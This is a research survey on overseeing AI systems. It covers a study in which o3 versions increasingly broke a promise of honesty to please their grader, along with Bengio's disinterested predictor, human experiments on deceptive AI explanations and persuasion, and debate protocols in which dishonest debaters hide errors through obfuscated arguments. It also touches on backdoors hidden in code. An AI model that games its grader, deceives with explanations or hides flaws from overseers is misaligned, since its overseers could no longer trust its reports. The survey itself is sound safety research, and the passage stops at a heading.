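It is hard to tell from agents' behavior whether real training makes them care about the score more than the task. A model that does what its grader rewards acts the same as a model that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader.

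Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They instilled the beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve an implausible claim in its instructions or recognize it as a test.

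They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In 14 coding evaluations where the two sides disagreed only about style, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also sided more with the grader. Pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader showed little or no such trend. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues used an open model trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

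The strength of the trend varied across evaluations, and o3 is an old model that, in these versions, had no safety training. The result is still good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader. The later version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so an overseer who reliably rewards disclosure may get it. But an overseer can't penalize an omission they don't notice, and a model that follows its grader closely has a strong incentive to learn which omissions go unnoticed.

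### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to remove this incentive at its source. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an AI system that estimates probabilities and has nothing to gain from what people do with them. Its training has to meet these main requirements:

- **Labeled data.** Every record is either a direct observation, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a record that somebody made a claim. "The Earth accelerates upward" goes in as something that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025. The system then has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.
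- **A fixed target.** The best possible score goes only to the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and the data by Bayes' rule. The score can't depend on whether anyone likes the answer.
- **No reward for consequences.** Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They can't even pick the version whose published forecasts came true most often, because a forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail.
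- **Answers as actions.** The predictor has to treat the release of a forecast as an event that changes the world, so that it can estimate what the forecast would cause.

In symbols, the target for a statement *y* in circumstances *x* is

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

where *P*₀ stands for the starting beliefs and *D*ₙ for the data.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule about consequences formally. If two possible futures are equally likely from the start, swapping them must make no difference to the training. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that the published forecast influences. A predictor that treats up and down as mirror images can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it equally strongly toward −5. The symmetry doesn't prevent the predictor from steering the number to zero,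 because zero is its own mirror image.

The safety argument concerns harms that take many coordinated wrong answers to bring about. Among all the predictors that fit the data equally well, Bengio and colleagues argue, very few make the particular pattern of errors that would lead to such a harm. Training has no direct reason to favor those few, since it never rewards consequences. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

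P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can accidentally multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Those two numbers are invented, because nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. The theorem is correct, but the safety of an actual predictor depends on both being small, and Bengio and colleagues give informal arguments that they are. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the starting beliefs to steer the result, and that the predictor learns what "this claim is true" means in fields where it has seen little except people's claims. They specify what data labeling has to achieve but don't provide a finished method. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing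 power, or agents that use the predictor as a component.

The proposal includes a safeguard against plausible but wrong explanations. A second part of the system, the Explainer, suggests statements relevant to a question, and the predictor gives each a probability and combines them. For the road charge, one statement might be that drivers will divert to the ring road. Bengio and colleagues argue that a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion must contain probabilities that contradict one another, and training penalizes contradictions. This should catch explanations whose steps don't lead to the stated effect, but no consistency test can catch a false account of the city that is consistent with itself.

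The Explainer could also omit the ring road. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the same research, Bengio accepts that such a system may withhold knowledge, though it won't lie. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows.) An omission does less damage here than with an agent that wants approval, because the overseer can ask for the probability that admissions will fall, and an honest answer takes the ring road into account even if the explanation leaves it out.

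Critics doubt that the approach will work as well in practice as on paper. In his introduction to an interview with Bengio, Wiblin reports that they also argue it may arrive too late, because the leading AI systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. The essay *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that a successful version would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as AI agents.

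An overseer who uses a predictor to search for plans can be misled even if the predictor is honest. Suppose an agent designs 100 road charges, none of which affects asthma, and the city picks the one with the best forecast. If the forecasts have independent errors of about 50 asthma admissions a year, the chosen charge will appear to prevent about 125 a year on average. An ideal Bayesian forecast would already allow for this, but a trained predictor only approximates one, and picking the best of 100 forecasts favors the plans whose benefits it overestimates most.

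## Experiments on people checking explained AI answers

Researchers can measure how well people catch an AI's mistakes by showing them answers the researchers know are wrong. Usually one group sees only the AI's answer and another also sees an explanation. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Most of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, or a simulated AI, so they are better evidence about people than about current AI systems.

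### When an explanation makes checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked 731 people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was real. The AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. People in pilot tests got 83.5% right on their own, so participants had no reason to defer to the AI. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

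In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. On mazes of 50 × 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and got more mazes right overall. In a small maze, finding the exit takes little more work than following a route to it, but in a large one it takes far more.

The researchers then gave other people the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). These people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the drawing, and about as many as those who got no explanation. In a small exploratory experiment, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

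People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, 76 people repeatedly chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller payment for a maze with an explanation as well. The offer changed after each choice to find where they valued the two options equally. They gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn route on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. People put a higher price on explanations that saved them more work, although 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

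Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people who accept an answer unchecked are making a choice about effort, and that they will check if checking is easy enough. The evidence for this is good, but only for mazes. The researchers had earlier tried to show the same thing with questions about Wikipedia passages, but saw little effect and stopped early. They suspect the passages were too easy to skim. In the maze experiments, the drawn routes also always exposed the AI's mistake, which an agent's causal story may not do. The researchers did not measure how much time the explanations saved.

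Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes the more general claim that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. Explanations clearly made this possible in only five tasks, the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. These included the mazes, trivia questions, and questions that a passage from Wikipedia could settle. In three other tasks the pair also did better, but they did so even when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The match is weaker evidence for the claim because Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were known.

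Most of the other explanations showed what had influenced the AI. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's delight at the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. So an accurate account of how an AI reached its answer can be useless for checking that answer. Conversely, if an AI found the exit of a maze by some obscure method and drew a route afterwards, the route would be just as easy to check.

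An explanation that is easy to check can make even a poor adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right about only 10%. If the explanations let this person recognize every correct answer from the AI, they can accept those and work out the rest alone:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

This assumes that the person never misjudges an explanation and that the AI is no more likely to be right about the images the person finds easy.

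Predictions are harder to verify than routes through a maze. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a valid route to one exit doesn't answer it. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to all three would help, but people would have to trust that each route was the shortest, since they can't see at a glance that no shorter one exists. An overseer deciding whether a road charge would cut asthma more than cleaner buses would has a similar problem.

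Chance also makes it hard to say when someone relied on a prediction too much. Fok and Weld describe an AI that makes the same forecast for two identical loan applications. One borrower repays and the other doesn't. If overreliance means accepting a forecast that turns out wrong, a lender who accepts both forecasts overrelied on the AI in one case but not the other, despite having the same information. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the lender had reason to expect the AI to do better than the lender would alone.

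### When an explanation only sounds right

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations in ordinary prose. They asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling readers. There were five groups of 16. One saw only the claims, and the others also saw one of the following:

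- ten passages from Wikipedia
- a paragraph in which ChatGPT gave its verdict and its reasons
- both the passages and the paragraph
- two paragraphs by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false

The model, GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table divides the claims by whether the model's verdict was right, even for the groups that never saw that verdict.

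| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they weren't telling them apart. ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better overall by accepting every verdict.

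These readers were a weak check on ChatGPT. They accepted 87% of its right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a reader's acceptance multiplied the odds that a verdict was right by about 1.3, which raised the probability from 78% to 83%.

Readers who also had the passages could have checked the explanation against them. They probably did read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim, but they still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts. Showing people arguments for both sides, as in a one-round debate, made them less likely to accept a wrong verdict but also less likely to accept a right one. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated this in its paragraph for the claim and wrote in its paragraph against it that he ranked fifth, so someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell from the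 paragraphs which was correct.

When readers who had only the explanation rejected a wrong one, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT denied a claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former chief justice, had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then gave facts that confirmed it. Better models contradict themselves less often, so readers can't rely on contradictions to spot wrong explanations.

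*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people also noticed some bad reasoning. In it, 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines were, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labeled each headline true or false, and people could change their ratings. About half the people also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Around half of the labels were wrong, and the explanations for those labels defended the wrong answer.

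Wrong labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Some of the wrong explanations would not have supported the label even if every statement in them had been true. These were 0.35 points less persuasive for false headlines, but the difference for true headlines was not statistically significant. So readers could sometimes tell that a conclusion didn't follow, but the explanations contained no evidence they could use to check the facts.

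Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations often agreed with what people already believed, leaving less to change. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They also measured shifts in belief, so their results can't be converted into accuracy figures like those for ChatGPT.

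People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected. An earlier report on the project, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also included trivia. In one example, the researchers marked the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This one error doesn't undermine the main results, but it shows that people who write such tests can also accept a wrong answer.

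How much an explanation helped depended largely on what people could compare it with, and how easily:

| Explanation | What people could check it against | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Route drawn on a large maze | The walls, at a glance | Lower than with a bare answer |
| The same route in words | The walls, one step at a time | About the same as with a bare answer |
| ChatGPT's paragraph with Wikipedia passages | Ten passages of text | 57% |
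| ChatGPT's paragraph alone | Their own knowledge, or contradictions within the paragraph | 65% |
| GPT-3's defense of a wrong label | Their own knowledge, or gaps in its logic | Belief shifted further than with a bare label |

A causal story can be like any of these. If the agent says that car trips fell by 15% in another city and puts the traffic counts next to the claim, the overseer can check that link almost as easily as a drawn route. If the agent only asserts the figure in a confident paragraph, the overseer may become more convinced without being better informed.

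### Forecasting with an assistant

Mazes and headlines have answers that somebody already knows. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, studied questions about the future. In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities that nobody would know for more than five weeks, such as the number of commercial flights in operation on December 31. Everyone could consult a chatbot, which was one of three kinds:

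- GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to follow the methods of skilled forecasters
- GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened before
- an older, weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts at all

The table shows the average errors, measured in standard deviations of the errors in the group with the weak model so that the six questions can be compared.

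| Chatbot | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Good forecasting advice | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately biased advice | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The two versions of GPT-4 Turbo cut the error by 24% and 28%, which was not a significant difference. A question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network had an unusually large effect on the result. Without it, the good adviser cut the error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, but the researchers did this analysis only after seeing the data.

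Surprisingly, even the biased adviser helped. When the researchers asked it directly how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, its answer was 471% too high, while the good adviser's was 20% too high. People with the biased adviser had an average error of 0.68 on this question, slightly below the 0.71 of people with the weak model, so they evidently didn't just copy the adviser's figure. But they did worse than the weak-model group on the dollar-ruble exchange rate.

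The biased adviser probably helped partly because even a rough figure is useful to someone who has no idea how many planes fly in a day. The scoring also counted only people's best guesses, so an overconfident adviser that gave far too narrow a range around a decent guess did not hurt their scores.

The experiment shows that an AI can improve people's forecasts, but not that its explanations do. Every group worked with a chatbot, and every group that received the forecasts could also discuss them. The questions were also about events rather than the effects of an action, such as how many planes would fly if a government raised the tax on tickets.

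### More claims than anyone can check

AI systems have become much more persuasive since these experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human experts in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, a person or an AI tried to persuade somebody to support a UK policy. Those being persuaded rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

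The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research, and earned bonuses that depended on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After two four-hour sessions, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them.

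In another test, professional fundraisers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People largely couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

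A conversation with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 checkable claims. At 2.5 minutes per claim, the time Si and colleagues' readers took with Wikipedia passages, checking them all would take more than an hour and a half. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The restricted AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, which would take half an hour to check. An overseer who lets an agent explain itself at any length could easily face the same problem, and can reduce it by limiting the number of links and requiring evidence for each.

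These results concern opinions about policy, which can't be scored as right or wrong, so they don't measure how often people accept false predictions. The effects also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. But an overseer usually decides soon after reading an explanation, when its effect is strongest.

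### An experiment that would measure the advantage

None of these experiments compares the cost of checking a stated consequence with the cost of predicting it unaided, at the same reliability. In the fact-checking study, even people with no help had a claim to judge. Everyone in the maze experiments saw the AI's answer during the test, and the forecasters all had a chatbot. A direct comparison could work like this:

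1. Researchers choose actions whose effects somebody has measured but not published, such as changes that a company tried on randomly selected customers. The results must be newer than the agent's training data.
2. For each action, everyone forecasts the same ten outcomes, such as cancellations, complaints and sales. Everyone can search the same records.
3. One group sees only the action. Another also learns which of the ten outcomes matters. The third group also reads what the agent says will happen to that outcome, and the fourth reads the agent's causal story too.
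4. Half of the agent's stated consequences are wrong. Some of the wrong ones come with stories that have already fooled other reviewers.
5. The researchers vary the time limit, for example from ten minutes to four hours. They score only the outcome that matters, and report separately on the cases where the agent was right and where it was wrong.

Asking the first group about ten outcomes keeps their predictions unaided. If the researchers asked only whether cancellations would fall, the question would give people a hint about where to look. The second group's results show how much of the benefit comes from that hint alone.

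The experiment would produce a curve for each group showing how accuracy rises with time. If people who see only the action need four hours to reach 80% accuracy and people with a causal story need one, the verification advantage is three hours. People with the story must reach 80% both when the agent is right and when it is wrong. Otherwise a story that merely persuades could seem to save time, as ChatGPT's explanations did.

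The experiment would take a lot of participants' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 80% accuracy, researchers would need about 290 independent judgments per group for right claims and another 290 for wrong ones. With a time limit of one hour per judgment, each group would take up to 580 hours. Judgments by the same person or about the same action aren't fully independent, so researchers would need more judgments than this.

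People who know that half the claims are wrong will also check more carefully than an overseer whose agent is nearly always right. A more realistic experiment might make only 5% of the claims wrong, but each group would then have to make 5,800 judgments to produce 290 about wrong claims.

The choice of actions matters as much as the number of judgments. The model of overseer effort predicts that checking saves a lot of effort when an overseer can easily rule out defeaters, as with a change to a server setting, and little or none when effects depend on many interacting causes. The experiment should include both kinds of action. Slow effects are the hardest to include, because a ten-year effect can only be measured for an action taken at least ten years ago, and the agent may have read about the outcome.

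## Using critics and debate to expose a wrong explanation

An overseer can check every link in a causal story about a road charge and still not think of the ring road, which the story leaves out. The overseer can have a second AI, the critic, look for a link that doesn't hold or an omitted fact that would defeat the story. The overseer then only has to confirm the flaw the critic names, which is usually much easier than finding it.

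In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from his time at OpenAI, Leike (2023) gave the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, so they can't judge the result reliably. But if another model points to a line and names an input for which it does the wrong thing, a person can check that claim.

### What a critic adds

In 2022, William Saunders, Leike and others at OpenAI tested a language model's critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for code. On errors that ChatGPT had made in ordinary use, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people who worked with it raised fewer false alarms than it did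 alone and caught about as many real bugs. Critics have improved a lot since then, and by 2026 AI models were finding bugs even in the kernels of proof checkers, as Breitner reported.

Leike recommended testing critics on flaws that researchers plant. The researchers take a real answer, damage it slightly, and show each evaluator either the original or the damaged version, with or without a critic's help. They then know which answers are worse, even if the task is too hard for the evaluators. His audience pointed out that a critic might learn to recognize tampering instead of errors. Leike also conceded that the flaws people plant may be easier to find than those an AI makes naturally.

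When a critic finds no flaw in a causal story, that is also evidence that the story is right, but its strength depends on how often the critic finds real flaws. Suppose 800 of 1,000 stories are right, and the critic finds a real flaw in 80% of the wrong ones. If the overseer judges every objection correctly, the 800 right stories and 40 wrong ones survive, so a surviving story has a 95% chance of being right. If the critic finds a real flaw in only 20% of the wrong stories, that chance falls to 83%. A critic with the same training as the agent may well overlook the same flaws the agent did.

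Some objections are hard to check. Proving that a bug exists may take a complicated test case, and the overseer may then need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test case. Leike pictured a series of such tasks, in which people judge each level with help from AI they trained on the level below. He thought the main difficulty was knowing when to trust the assistant. A system that could tell when a task was too hard for its trainers to evaluate might behave arbitrarily on it.

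### A debate about the ring road

The critic can be wrong too, so the agent needs a chance to reply. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems learn by playing against themselves.

Suppose the agent claims once more that the road charge will prevent 100 asthma admissions a year. A debate might go like this:

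1. The agent sets out its four links, from fewer car trips to fewer asthma attacks.
2. The critic challenges the link from less exhaust to cleaner air. It argues that drivers will take the ring road to avoid the charge, which will make the air dirtier on the estates beside it.
3. The agent replies that the ring road is already full, so few drivers can switch to it, and cites traffic counts from a nearby junction.
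4. The critic accepts the counts but says that the city made them while repairs had closed a lane.
5. The overseer looks up the dates in the repair log.

If the log shows a closure, the counts don't prove that the ring road is normally full, and the agent loses. The overseer has tested a claim about asthma without needing to know anything about the disease. The result shows only that the agent could not defend one link in its explanation, so the charge may still work.

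If the log shows no closure, the agent wins, but the overseer has still seen only a small part of its case. The overseer has reason to trust the rest because the critic had every incentive to attack the weakest point, and this was the best objection it could find. The overseer also gains little understanding. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about AI debates with human judges, describes a more ambitious hope that the person ends up fully understanding why the answer is correct.

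*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played both the debaters and the judges. Barnes and Christiano had to add several rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning. One problem was that a debater could make a series of true statements that were misleading as a whole because of what they left out. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything said so far, so that the other side could attack the omission.

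Judging forecasts required a different rule. Suppose the honest probability of an event is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer to the result, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 points higher than the honest one when the event happens and about 5.3 points lower when it doesn't, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

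### What the theory promises

A judge who can only read and check a proof can settle questions in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect play on both sides, a debate lets the same judge settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Interactive proofs reach the same class but require a formula that both sides accept, while a debate can end with a question about a document such as a repair log.

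Suppose an argument has 1,048,576 steps and one of them is wrong. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, the judge has to check only one step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. If debate can decide a problem, it can do so with the judge checking a number of places that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

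Irving and colleagues also tried a toy version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents argued for different digits by revealing pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The PSPACE result assumes that the judge is right about the last step and that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real systems to have. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a capable system would understand a problem well enough to know which part of an argument to attack, even if the full argument was far too long for anyone to read. After their experiments, they concluded that this was too optimistic.

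### Errors that neither side can find

In the million-step argument, the critic must be able to identify which half contains the error each time the argument is split. If it guesses every time, it reaches the faulty step in about one in a million debates, and in the rest the judge checks a correct step.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the error. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied. They explain the method with formal logic. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that nobody can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. The debater supports F with two claims:

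- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without settling A. The debater can then defend each claim with two more in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

A long causal story can have the same problem. The table includes two stories of 100 links each, one with only true links and one with a single false link that nobody can locate.

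| | Right story | Wrong story |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent says about any link | It is true | It is almost certainly true |
| What the critic says about any link | It has a 1% chance of being false | It has a 1% chance of being false |
| Chance that 10 links chosen at random are all true | 100% | 90% |

The critic says the same thing about both stories, honestly about the wrong one and dishonestly about the right one. An overseer who began with even odds, checked ten links and found them all true would be only 53% confident that the story was right. To have a 95% chance of finding the false link in a wrong story, they would have to check 95 of the 100 links, so the debate would save almost no work. In one of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least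 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

In a cleaner example from cryptography, a fast test shows that a 600-digit number has factors without finding any. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to identify the false one in every round. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool a real judge, because the critic could explain why failing to find a factor proves little. The physics arguments worried them more, because an expert who has solved many similar problems may sense that an approach is suspicious but be unable to justify that to a layperson.

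They concluded that if the debaters' computing power is limited, a debate can establish only what the debaters could have proved by writing out the whole argument for a checker. This excludes many arguments because, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument may be short in a form that an AI can judge but too long for the AI to write out in a form that people can judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a version of debate in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but the debaters have to write out the full argument.

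### Making the agent find the critic's mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the burden of locating an error from the critic to the agent. In their protocol, the agent is the prover and the critic is the estimator:

1. The agent breaks its claim into a few parts that together support it.
2. The critic gives a probability that each part is true, without having to say which one is false.
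3. The agent picks a part, says whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that part into smaller ones.
4. They repeat this until a part is simple enough for the overseer to judge.

The agent scores points only if it correctly names the direction of the critic's error, and it scores more for larger errors, in proportion to their size. The error is measured by comparing the critic's previous probabilities with its new ones, except in the last round, when they are compared with the overseer's judgment. Later rounds are worth more, so an honest agent that loses points early can win them back when the overseer rules.

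Suppose the agent breaks a false claim into ten parts, and one part is false but neither side knows which. The critic gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The agent picks one part and says 90% is too low. It is probably right, but only by 10 points. If it hides the error the same way in the next round, the gap shrinks to about one point. The agent earns very little, and the critic wins without finding the flaw.

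In code review, the critic might not know where a bug is but could still question whether any given function works. An honest programmer answers with enough tests to show that the code probably works as intended, even if a few of the tests prove little. A programmer who has hidden a bug where nobody can find it can't show that any of the critic's doubts are unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a critic can beat a dishonest agent on average, with computing power comparable to the agent's. They also prove that an honest agent can beat any critic, provided that it can judge every part correctly and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

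P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ is a fixed number that measures how sensitive the argument is. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would take flaws in a quarter of the favorable studies. If each favorable study has a 1% chance of being flawed, then on average 1% of them are flawed, and the chance that a quarter of them are can't be more than 4%. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are and even if their flaws tend to occur together. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition in 2026, after finding that an error in the original one had undermined the main theorem.)

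The guarantee also covers only the average over many questions, so it suits training better than a single decision about a city. The computing power the critic needs grows as 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of parts in each round, and with ten parts that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good enough critic exists by describing a way to build it, but that method requires the true answers at every step, so nobody could carry it out. Training might find such a critic by other means.

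### Whether forecasts are stable enough

A causal story is right only if all its links hold. If each link has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the story is wrong can reach 4% with four links and 100% with 100 links. So in a simple chain, ρ equals the number of links. The number of training debates needed before the rewards become informative grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With three rounds of ten parts each, a stable argument with ρ = 4 needs on the order of 64 debates, while a chain needs on the order of 1,000. Inspecting parts at random would also take about 1,000, so the protocol is no more efficient than random inspection for a simple chain.

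Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability to be common in empirical science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. They suggest that mathematical claims, which can depend on every step, could go to a proof checker such as Lean instead. Forecasts of what an action will do have features of both. They rely on a chain of links, and the evidence for each link is usually noisy but overlapping, which makes for stability. If traffic fell in 12 of the 15 cities that introduced a charge, a counting error in one city changes little. But one false link can still break the chain, and nobody can formally prove a claim about how drivers will behave.

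Claims about a net effect can be even more unstable, because a small error about one path can turn a net benefit into a net harm. An agent can make its forecast more stable by claiming less, for example that admissions will fall by at least 20 when its best estimate is 100, or by showing that several separate paths lead to the same effect. If it can't do either, an honest agent may lose the debate even though its prediction is true. The protocol has to reject such predictions to remain safe, because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

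### Debates with real judges

Experiments on debate have mostly used questions with known answers. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read, using quotations that software had verified. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When weaker language models were the judges, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had found a smaller benefit with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer.

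The judges in both experiments could rely on the quotations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate also helped AI judges when the debaters had a text the judges lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed. This fits the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which paragraphs arguing both sides gave readers little to check and helped them less than Wikipedia passages did.

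Two studies from 2025 tested debate under harder conditions. Salman Rahman and colleagues had people with strong views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it. Participants were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after a conversation with one. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI could oversee one that was 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the weaker player in chess would expect to score about 9%. They estimated that the weaker AI would succeed about 52% of the time in debates, but only about 10% of the time when it had to detect a backdoor hidden in code. Debate therefore worked better than an unaided search for a hidden flaw, though 52% is far too low to rely on. No judge in these experiments had to say what an untried action would do.

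### Judging research before anyone has done it

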